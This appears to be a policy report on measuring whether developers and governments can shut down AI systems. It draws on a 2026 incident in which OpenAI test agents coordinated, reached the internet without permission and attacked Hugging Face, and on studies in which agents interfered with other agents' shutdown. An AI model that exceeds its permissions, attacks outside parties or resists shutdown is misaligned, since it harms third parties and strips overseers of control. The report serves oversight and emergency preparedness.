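| 23 July | Staff report all work with the research model's family shut down | 12 days |
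| 25 July | OpenAI stops training and running the research model | 14 days |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version | 18 days |

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI discovered the attack on 19 or 20 July. The alert on 19 July concerned agents' activity inside OpenAI's systems. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced some of the credentials. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, gives the same sequence. OpenAI had also contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach affected its data.

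By then the attack was over. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. Hugging Face therefore stopped the attack without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI later stopped the tests that had caused it.

About 97% of OpenAI's delay between the first breach and the start of the stop came before the monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff then took another five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests, which is a long time in an emergency. Agents kept working throughout, and one solved its assigned task at 17:34, three minutes before the stop began.

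OpenAI also had earlier warnings. Around 26 May an internal team noticed that agents were communicating with one another and reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, staff took the affected service offline, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

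Counting from the alert on 27 June, OpenAI took 22 days to stop the tests, and for most of that time it had not decided to stop them. The 15-minute notification rule at American nuclear plants does not cover this kind of delay, because the 15 minutes start only when staff declare an emergency.

In another case, which took longer to discover, an OpenAI agent reached Medicare files in Australia on 18 June and the company learned of it in August, at least 44 days later. After a delay that long, a shutdown command that takes five minutes is little better than one that takes five hours.

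### The version that staff missed

A developer must find every running copy of a model before it can stop them all. On 23 July OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family and locked down its weights. Six days later the company found another *checkpoint* (a version saved during training) still in use. It received little traffic, which may be why staff had overlooked it.

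OpenAI also reports stopping all training and use of the research model on 25 July, two days after it had supposedly shut down the whole model family. The first report may have left out some training jobs, or the order of 25 July may have also covered models derived from the original. Either way, a verifier who accepted the 23 July statement would have recorded a complete stop too early.

This happened inside one company, with a model it had never released. A model that customers also use through several cloud providers would be harder to trace. OpenAI was still developing tools to find and halt tests across the company by type of work, agent or task, which suggests its staff had no quick way to do this in July.

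### The 30-minute rule

In August, 31 members of Congress led by Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked OpenAI how it would prevent another such incident. OpenAI's reply, which Casar (2026) dates to 31 August and press reports date to 2 September, described a new rule for the most serious alerts. According to Digital Trends, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

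The rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. On 27 June the alert was genuine, but staff judged that it did not justify stopping the test. Under the new rule they would have had to pause if OpenAI classed the alert as severe enough. The company was still deciding which behaviour would trigger which response, and how widely the rule applies depends on those decisions.

OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors identify worrying activity. If staff had met both targets on 19 July, they would have paused the tests by about 13:03, more than four and a half hours before they actually began to pause them. But the 30-minute limit on the decision does not restrict how long the pause takes to reach every machine, and it does not address activity that the monitors miss.

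By OpenAI's own estimate in the incident report, its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. Its researchers had already studied that incident closely. A staged incident of a new kind that responders did not expect would be a better test. An outside observer could time it from the agent's first forbidden action until the last process stopped.

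For now, people decide when to shut a system down. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI's eventual goal is a fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. This would remove the delay while staff deliberate, but a false alarm could stop legitimate work. A verifier would therefore need to measure both missed incidents and unnecessary stops.

### What outsiders confirmed about OpenAI's response

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour, and they published a 91-page analysis on 26 August. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 7 and 13 July, while Casar's letter gives the start date as 26 June. Both give the same end date, six days before the alert, so the investigation could not confirm when OpenAI began stopping the tests or whether it stopped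 them all.

The investigators did help show how large the problem was. Casar, summarising the published reports, writes that roughly 1,200 agents coordinated with one another and about 700 took part in the attack. He objects that the investigators had only six days of supervised access and did not see all the models' output. The investigators also acknowledged that their analysis, which relied partly on AI, might contain errors.

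The first and last actions in the table are two days apart, but Hugging Face counted four and a half days of activity, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. OpenAI logged agents preparing on other companies' services from 9 July, which may explain the difference. If the attack began then, OpenAI's monitoring took about ten days to raise the alert that exposed it.

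The evidence for the shutdown is much weaker. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its findings, but the published times for stopping the tests and the research model come from OpenAI itself. OpenAI did not give Casar the logs he had requested. In a letter to OpenAI on 9 September, US senator Blumenthal (2026) raised reports that the company had restricted independent auditing of the failures.

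### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and, for selected security partners, Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered the company not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The order, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

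The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but it took effect immediately, and the company could not check users' nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic therefore withdrew access for everyone.

Anthropic also disagreed with the order, arguing in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow way around the model's safeguards did not justify a recall. The administration blamed the company's response to the problem, which a senior official called reckless, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). The suspension is better evidence about compulsion than OpenAI's decision to stop its own tests, because Anthropic complied with an order it opposed.

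Anthropic received the order at 21:21 UTC. Public notices give some idea of how quickly access ended:

- At 00:50 UTC, 3 hours 29 minutes after the order, Anthropic's status page announced the suspension, according to a copy in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026).
- At 01:26, apparently also UTC, Amazon's cloud business told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access in every region. The notice appears in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).
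- At 08:25 UTC, about 11 hours after the order, the web-hosting company Netlify reported that requests to Fable 5 through its service were failing, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026).

These times show when the notices were posted, not when the last request succeeded. Anthropic may have cut off its own customers well before its status page changed, and some users of other platforms may have kept access for longer. An outsider could have measured the actual cutoff times cheaply by sending a short request through each platform every minute and recording when the answers stopped.

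The suspension lasted 18 days if it ended when the government lifted its controls on 30 June, or 19 if it ended when Anthropic restored access on its own platforms on 1 July. Anthropic said access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft would follow as quickly as possible. Some American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 earlier, after the government gave its approval on 26 June. DW reports that Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments on security and cooperation.

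Customers lost access to Fable 5 during the suspension, but the model did not stop running everywhere. Anthropic trained a new safeguard for it in that time and government researchers tested the safeguard, which almost certainly required running the model. The episode therefore shows how quickly a company can withdraw a product, but does not show how quickly it can stop a model from running.

The evidence about users is anecdotal. In *Fable 5 Model Not Available*, a thread on the forum for the coding tool Cursor, one customer who had just upgraded their plan to use Fable asked for a downgrade and a refund. Tech Jacks Solutions relayed reports that Anthropic would refund recent upgrades if customers cancelled by 20 June. Customers could still use Anthropic's older models, and few organisations could have come to depend on Fable in three days. Withdrawing a model that hospitals or banks had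 used for a year would probably cause much more disruption.

### Pauses in training

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training between July and September. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped the research model involved in the attack and models derived from it. Staff moved the saved versions to restricted storage and removed copies from their original locations. They did not delete the model, so keeping it stopped depends on who can access that storage and who can approve a restart.

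Pausing training is easier than withdrawing a product in that no customers are waiting for answers. OpenAI reports that the July incident did not affect the availability of its products. A company that pauses voluntarily can also choose which jobs to stop and let a training run save its progress first. In an emergency, it might have to interrupt every job at once, including some it did not know were related.

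A voluntary pause is good evidence that managers will accept some delay and expense for safety. It is weaker evidence that they would stop a profitable service, or do so while competitors carried on. An outsider would need records from the machines to tell a full pause from one that left smaller experiments running.

### Stops that nobody has measured

These events show that developers can stop their own work and withdraw their own products. The Fable order came closest to a compelled stop, but the company carried it out itself within hours. Nobody had to stop a model whose developer resisted or had lost control of its systems. The Next Web reports that the European Commission has had the power since 2 August to require a general-purpose model's withdrawal from the EU market, but this does not show how officials would enforce an order if a company refused.

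No outsider confirmed a complete stop either. OpenAI missed a version of its research model, and Anthropic's suspension concerned access. Even if all three kinds of stoppage counted as successes, that would only put the chance of failure below about 63% at 95% confidence. The stoppages were also too different to count as repeated trials.

The stops also affected only a few models at a time, so the people dealing with the problem could still use others. Tom's Hardware reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese model with published weights to help end the attack. OpenAI later used its own models to search its systems for weaknesses. If every advanced model had stopped at once, both companies would have had to do that work without them.

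## Measuring whether a society could shut down its AI systems

In the stoppages of 2026, each company had to deal with only a few of its own models. A government might one day need to stop a system running in hundreds of data centres with dozens of owners, some of whom do not know what their customers' machines are doing. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 already lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), but having a plan is weak evidence that anyone could carry it out.

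*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates emergencies in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be impossible. Shutdown capability matters in the first kind, where control can still be regained. The paper recommends investing in defences that limit what an AI system could attack for the second kind.

To shut down a dangerous AI system, people have to detect the danger, decide lawfully to act, deliver the order, know where the system runs, stop it, confirm that it has stopped, and keep it off. Meanwhile, hospitals and power companies have to manage without it, and eventually someone has to restart it safely. A failure in any of these nine tasks could spoil the shutdown, so each needs its own test.

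### Who would have to act

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University, puts the possible responses in the United States in order. The last, cutting electricity from the grid, is the least precise and the most costly.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer, or the firm using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
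| 2 | Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its logins | Developer, cloud provider | It has logins that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer does not control |
| 4 | Shut down the data centre | Its operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Compel network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers and exchanges, data-centre landlords | One missed connection keeps it online, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
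| 6 | Cut power from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the system also runs abroad |

They illustrate the ladder with a mid-sized company that licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial hacking and runs it on rented machines. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals. It creates new logins for itself and sends the company false records, so the company's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The original developer cannot shut it down because it controls neither the adapted model nor the machines.

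The paper concludes that, in such a case, neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut the power. If the companies did not act voluntarily, the realistic route would be through the courts. Even a lawful power cut might not work, because data centres that lost their grid connection in two recent events kept running on backup supplies. A utility's record of opening a breaker would therefore not prove that any machine had stopped.

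Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji's article *AI Kill Switches*, from CSET, a technology policy research centre at Georgetown University, asks who has technical control at each level, from chips and buildings to networks and software. That person or company may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. Measures at each level can be narrow or broad. A network company can block one address or cut many connections, and a data-centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

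The right response depends on the incident. If a customer misuses a commercial model, the developer might only need to restrict that customer's access, while an escaped agent might require several broad measures at once. According to the CSET article, officials issuing an order may need to know where the incident comes from, which measures would end it with the least disruption, whom to contact, and how to verify the result. A verifier can test whether officials can get this information in time.

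### What past incidents show

Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, counted how often anyone had stopped an AI system that was causing harm. The data came from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Perez used 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop the method, then had two language models from rival companies classify the other 1,400 independently. Perez resolved their disagreements under rules fixed in advance and removed 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part.

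In 972 (80%) of the remaining 1,213 incidents, no person or mechanism interrupted the system. Of the 241 stops, only 32 were automatic cut-offs inside the system. Companies, regulators, courts and service providers made the other 209.

Financial Express overstates the finding when it reports that 80% of the incidents had "no usable stop". In 340 of those 972 cases, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, about 52% of all the incidents, a stop was possible only if someone first supplied a missing part. Perez judged that part to be legal authority in 506 cases and technology in 126.

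That division is less certain than the overall count. The two models agreed in about 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Perez also chose to count deepfakes and similar content spread through online platforms as legal gaps, which raises the legal share. Among *agentic* systems, which act over several steps with little supervision, the pattern reversed, and technology was the missing part in 30 of 35 cases.

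The published figures also imply that unused stops outnumbered missing ones in incidents with agentic systems, a result Perez does not emphasise. Of the 120 incidents, someone or something stopped the system in about 38 and a stop was missing in 35, which leaves about 47 in which a stop was available but nobody used it. Agentic systems are the closest to those in a future emergency, so this suggests that noticing a problem and deciding to stop the system deserve as much testing as the switch. The numbers are small, however, and Perez considers the classification by autonomy the least reliable. Two-thirds of these incidents also involved physical harm, so they may be a poor guide to software agents.

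None of this shows how likely a future shutdown is to fail. The database collects things that went wrong, so it might not include a quick stop that prevented any harm.

### From warning to order

The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that governments and developers share no criteria for detecting a loss of control, and that there is no clear threshold for when one should trigger an emergency response. It recommends agreed criteria, set escalation procedures and regular exercises.

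The clock in such an exercise should start with the system's first forbidden act, since nearly all of OpenAI's delay in July 2026 came before the alert. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a faster response during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. After detecting unusual data transfers on 28 July, the institute ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. That is a good time for the steps after detection, but it does not include the period before anyone noticed.

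Many organisations would not stop an agent even after detecting a problem. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* cites a January survey of 418 people who work in computing and security. Of these, 11% said they automatically block an agent that exceeds its assigned work, 38% said they require human approval and 24% said they only record what it did. The security company CrowdStrike now sells a tool that ends an agent's work and prevents it from restarting. But Ariel Parnes of the security firm Mitiga points out in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents* that having a way to stop an agent doesn't tell you when to use it.

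Governments can rehearse the decision. RAND ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency four times with different participants, who advised an imaginary US president during a huge cyberattack. At first they did not know who was responsible. About a week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack. Repeating the scenario with different groups can show how much the outcome depends on who takes part. But the organisers revealed the cause at a set time, so the exercise could not measure how long real investigators would need to find it.

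A test of legal authority would require officials to draft a real order against a fictional system, find a judge at night and defend the order against a lawyer arguing for the company. Some scenarios should be false alarms, so that officials do not learn that shutting the system down is always the right answer.

Deciding to shut down an AI system may be hard even when the facts are clear. In Hall's Scientific American article *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer of RAND says that companies have incentives not to use a kill switch, because a shutdown would hurt their operations and competitive position. An exercise in which nobody stands to lose money will make the decision look easier than it is.

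### Finding and stopping every copy

Running a model takes much less computing power than training it. As Colgan and colleagues point out, the places that could run a dangerous system are therefore smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it. Somani and colleagues recommend tracking computing resources, but someone still has to check that the resulting list is complete.

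*Capture-recapture*, a method biologists use to count fish in a lake, might help estimate how many AI sites are missing from an official register. Suppose the register lists 900 sites. A separate team, using electricity data and records of chip sales, finds 200 sites, of which 170 are on the register. The register seems to cover about 85% of all sites (170/200), which puts the total at about 1,059 (900/0.85), so roughly 159 are missing. The method assumes that a site missing from the register is as easy for the second team to find as any other. Owners who avoid the register probably avoid other records too, so the true number of missing sites is likely to be higher.

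Once officials know where a system runs, they need to know that it will stop. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes that organisations run a *stand-down drill* before giving agents access to their systems. Staff order the agents to stop, then check that the agents are inactive and can no longer reach any system. An agent consists of a model and a *harness*, the software that connects it to files, accounts and tools. A model may reply that it has stopped while the harness can still carry out actions.

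Tsipursky's *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command* describes a similar drill for broadband companies. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless, simulated changes, including a queued update to a customer's account and a pending message to a supplier. Halfway through, the company withdraws the agent's permission. Someone then checks independently whether the queued actions stopped, the agent's logins stopped working, its delegated tasks ended, and the logs recorded what happened.

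Homeland Security News Wire argues that organisations must run the drill with agents working as a team, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated even though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. A September 2026 study of 17 models, described by Financial Express, also supports testing teams. Agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of multi-agent runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs. They interfered more when more agents were present and when the shutdown was harder to reverse. Telling them not to interfere reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it. These controlled experiments do not show how often agents would interfere with a real shutdown, but they suggest that a drill with two agents and an immediate restart could be too easy.

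The law neglects confirmation more than any other step in a shutdown. Perez found that the EU's AI Act requires companies and authorities to notify one another about dangerous systems but does not require anyone to confirm that a system has stopped running. When the US Federal Trade Commission ordered two companies to delete face-recognition models, it relied on their sworn statements that they had done so.

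To test whether an operator can confirm a shutdown, a verifier can secretly leave one harmless copy running and see whether the operator reports a complete stop. This would imitate what happened at OpenAI, where staff overlooked a version of the research model for six days. The verifier also needs records that the operator does not control, such as a cloud provider's bills or network traffic. A power meter can show that a whole data hall has shut down, but one copy still running would barely change the reading.

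### Keeping systems off and managing without them

A system can be stopped successfully and still cause harm later. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, using both hand brakes and air brakes. The locomotive that supplied the air brakes caught fire, and firefighters shut it down. The air leaked away, the hand brakes could not hold the train alone, and it rolled into the town and killed 47 people. Canadian and American regulators responded with orders on how to secure parked trains. Perez uses the case to show that rules must also cover how a stopped system is left.

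A stopped AI system could start again through a scheduled job, a backup or an old password. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, suggests that organisations ask how long they would need to replace every credential, and when they last did so "for real rather than on paper".

Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests in Hall's article that each data-centre chip could require a regular signal, perhaps every minute, to keep working. Officials could then stop the chips by withholding the signal, without having to send a new order to each site. But a fault in the signal or an attack on its source could also switch off everything that depended on it.

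Emergency planners also need to know whether essential services could keep running during a shutdown. The Eurasia Review article says defence programmes should demonstrate that their operators can continue essential functions without AI. Hospitals and utilities could do the same. A hospital might switch off its AI scheduling for one busy day while a regulator compares the number of patients treated with a minimum the hospital set beforehand. The result would also help officials decide whether to order a shutdown, since they have good reason to hesitate if they do not know whether hospitals can cope.

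Restarting an AI system needs conditions too. When the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, it set no date for the aircraft's return. It later specified the corrections each aircraft needed before flying again. Perez finds no counterpart to this sequence in AI governance. A verifier could test the person who approves a restart in the same way as the person who confirms a stop, by deliberately leaving a fault in place.

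### Nine indicators

The last column of the table shows which measures a source proposes and which are inferences. All the numerical limits are inferences and would need adjusting for the system and the danger.

| Link | Indicator | Test | Witness | Failure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the need | Minutes from a forbidden act until a responsible person sees an alert | Unannounced, harmless staged incident | Verifier who staged it | Over 60 minutes | Inference from the gaps found by Somani and colleagues |
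| Deciding | Minutes from the alert to a lawful order | Unannounced exercise with the real officials and a judge | Auditor from outside their agencies | Over 120 minutes, or an order after a false alarm | Inference from the work of Colgan and colleagues and RAND |
| Delivering the order | Percentage of operators who acknowledge it within 15 minutes | Message at a random hour, occasionally a forged one | Auditor with the message logs | Below 100%, or anyone obeys a forgery | Inference from the questions posed by Feldgoise and colleagues |
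| Knowing where systems run | Percentage of independently found sites that are on the register | Second count by a different method | Body that does not keep the register | Below 99% | Tracking from Somani and colleagues; measure is an inference |
| Stopping them | Minutes until the last task ends | Stand-down drill with a team of agents | Verifier with access to machine records | Anything still running after 30 minutes | Drill from Homeland Security News Wire and Tsipursky |
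| Confirming the stop | Minutes to a correct report, and number of false ones | One harmless copy left running in secret | Verifier, using a cloud provider's records | Over 60 minutes, or one false report | Independent check from Tsipursky; hidden copy is an inference |
| Keeping them off | Unauthorised restarts in seven days | Attempts with old passwords, backups and scheduled jobs | Verifier | One restart | Inference, partly from the SANS Institute's question |
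| Running essential services | Hours at or above a minimum level of service | One AI service off on a busy day | The industry's regulator | Under 24 hours | Principle from Eurasia Review; measure is an inference |
| Restarting safely | Percentage of planted faults found before restart | Request to restart with one fault unrepaired | Second reviewer | Below 100% | Inference from Perez's account of the 737 MAX |

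A country should not average these results into one score, because it could do perfectly on eight links and still fail if nobody knew where the machines were. It can add the times, however. If each timed link took the longest time allowed and officials already had a complete register, people would confirm the stop 4 hours and 45 minutes after the first forbidden act. That would have interrupted the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted almost two days according to OpenAI's logs, but it would be too slow for an attack that did its damage in an hour.

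### Why a shutdown tolerates fewer gaps than a warning

Suppose 40 operators must all obey a shutdown order and each has a 98% chance of doing so. If their chances are independent, the probability that all 40 comply is 0.98^40, or about 0.45. The shutdown is therefore more likely than not to be incomplete, even though each operator seems reliable. For a 95% chance that all 40 comply, each would need about a 99.87% chance of complying. To support that figure at 95% confidence from tests alone, each operator would need about 2,300 successful drills in a row.

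The operators' chances of complying may not be independent. If they all receive orders through one communications service, and its failure is the only thing that can go wrong, then all 40 comply 98% of the time and none complies in the other 2%. A complete stop is then more likely than if the operators failed independently, but any failure involves all of them. Colgan and colleagues add that a hostile system could cause several failures at once by deceiving staff or compromising the computers that carry the order. The success rate in such an emergency would therefore probably be lower than in drills where nothing resists.

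When a shutdown order goes to many sites, even a high compliance rate can leave some running. In the 2023 test of the US Emergency Alert System, 93.6% of the participants that reported had retransmitted the message. If 1,000 AI sites complied with a shutdown order at that rate, 64 would keep running. Repeating the order would leave about four if it worked equally well the second time. But a site that failed to shut down the first time because of a wrong telephone number or an uncooperative owner would probably fail again.

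A public warning can tolerate such gaps because most listeners can receive another station. Redundancy makes a shutdown harder, however, because one surviving copy of an AI system may be able to continue the work of the others or start new copies.

Whether 64 sites still running are too many depends on the purpose of the shutdown. If a faulty AI service is overloading a payment network, stopping 936 of 1,000 sites may remove most of the load. If an agent can copy itself, one remaining site may be enough for it to recover. If it can also move to new machines faster than people can detect it and issue an order, Colgan and colleagues think cutting the power is unlikely to work. Depending on their size, the 64 sites might hold 1% of the computing power or half of it, so verifiers should report both the number of sites still running and their share of computing power.

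### Testing a country in parts

Stopping every AI system in the country at once would be the most direct test, but it could interrupt medical care, payments and defences against cyberattacks. Officials can learn much of the same from smaller tests, such as stopping all AI services in one region for an hour or stopping one service everywhere. The regional test would show how local organisations cope when several services fail together, and the single-service test would show whether the developer can find every copy. Neither test would show what happens when no other region or service can take over, a situation that Facebook's drills had not covered before its 2021 outage.

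Rotating tests can cover the individual sites. If inspectors chose 50 of 1,000 sites at random each month and watched each one shut down a harmless test system, a year without a failure would give them 600 successes. That would put the failure rate below about 0.5% at 95% confidence. Up to five sites might still fail to stop in an emergency, along with any sites missing from the register. Inspectors should draw each month's sample from all 1,000 sites, including those already tested, so that operators know they can't relax after a visit.

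Publishing the results could show attackers which sites respond slowly or which login system to disable. But complete secrecy would let operators and officials hide their failures. The verifier could publish national totals immediately, including first attempts that failed, and withhold the technical details until the operator had repaired the fault or a fixed deadline had passed. The regulator would receive everything from the start. The deadline would give operators a reason to make repairs, though attackers might still learn something if a repair ran past it.

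Models with published weights and machines in other countries are harder to include in such measurements. Vermeer told Hall that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial" but that a global one would be almost impossible. Anyone reporting a national success rate should therefore state how much computing power it covers and not count unknown copies as stopped. To estimate how far copies spread, researchers could publish a small, harmless model with a hidden marker, ask hosting companies to remove it after a month and count the copies that remain online, though this would miss private copies. For foreign hardware, two governments could exchange practice shutdown orders, as countries already exchange messages in international nuclear exercises, and then each stop one agreed service on its own territory.

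Somani and colleagues warn that an AI system may also behave differently when tested. Some of the unannounced drills should therefore use methods that do not need the system's cooperation, such as disconnecting the machines.
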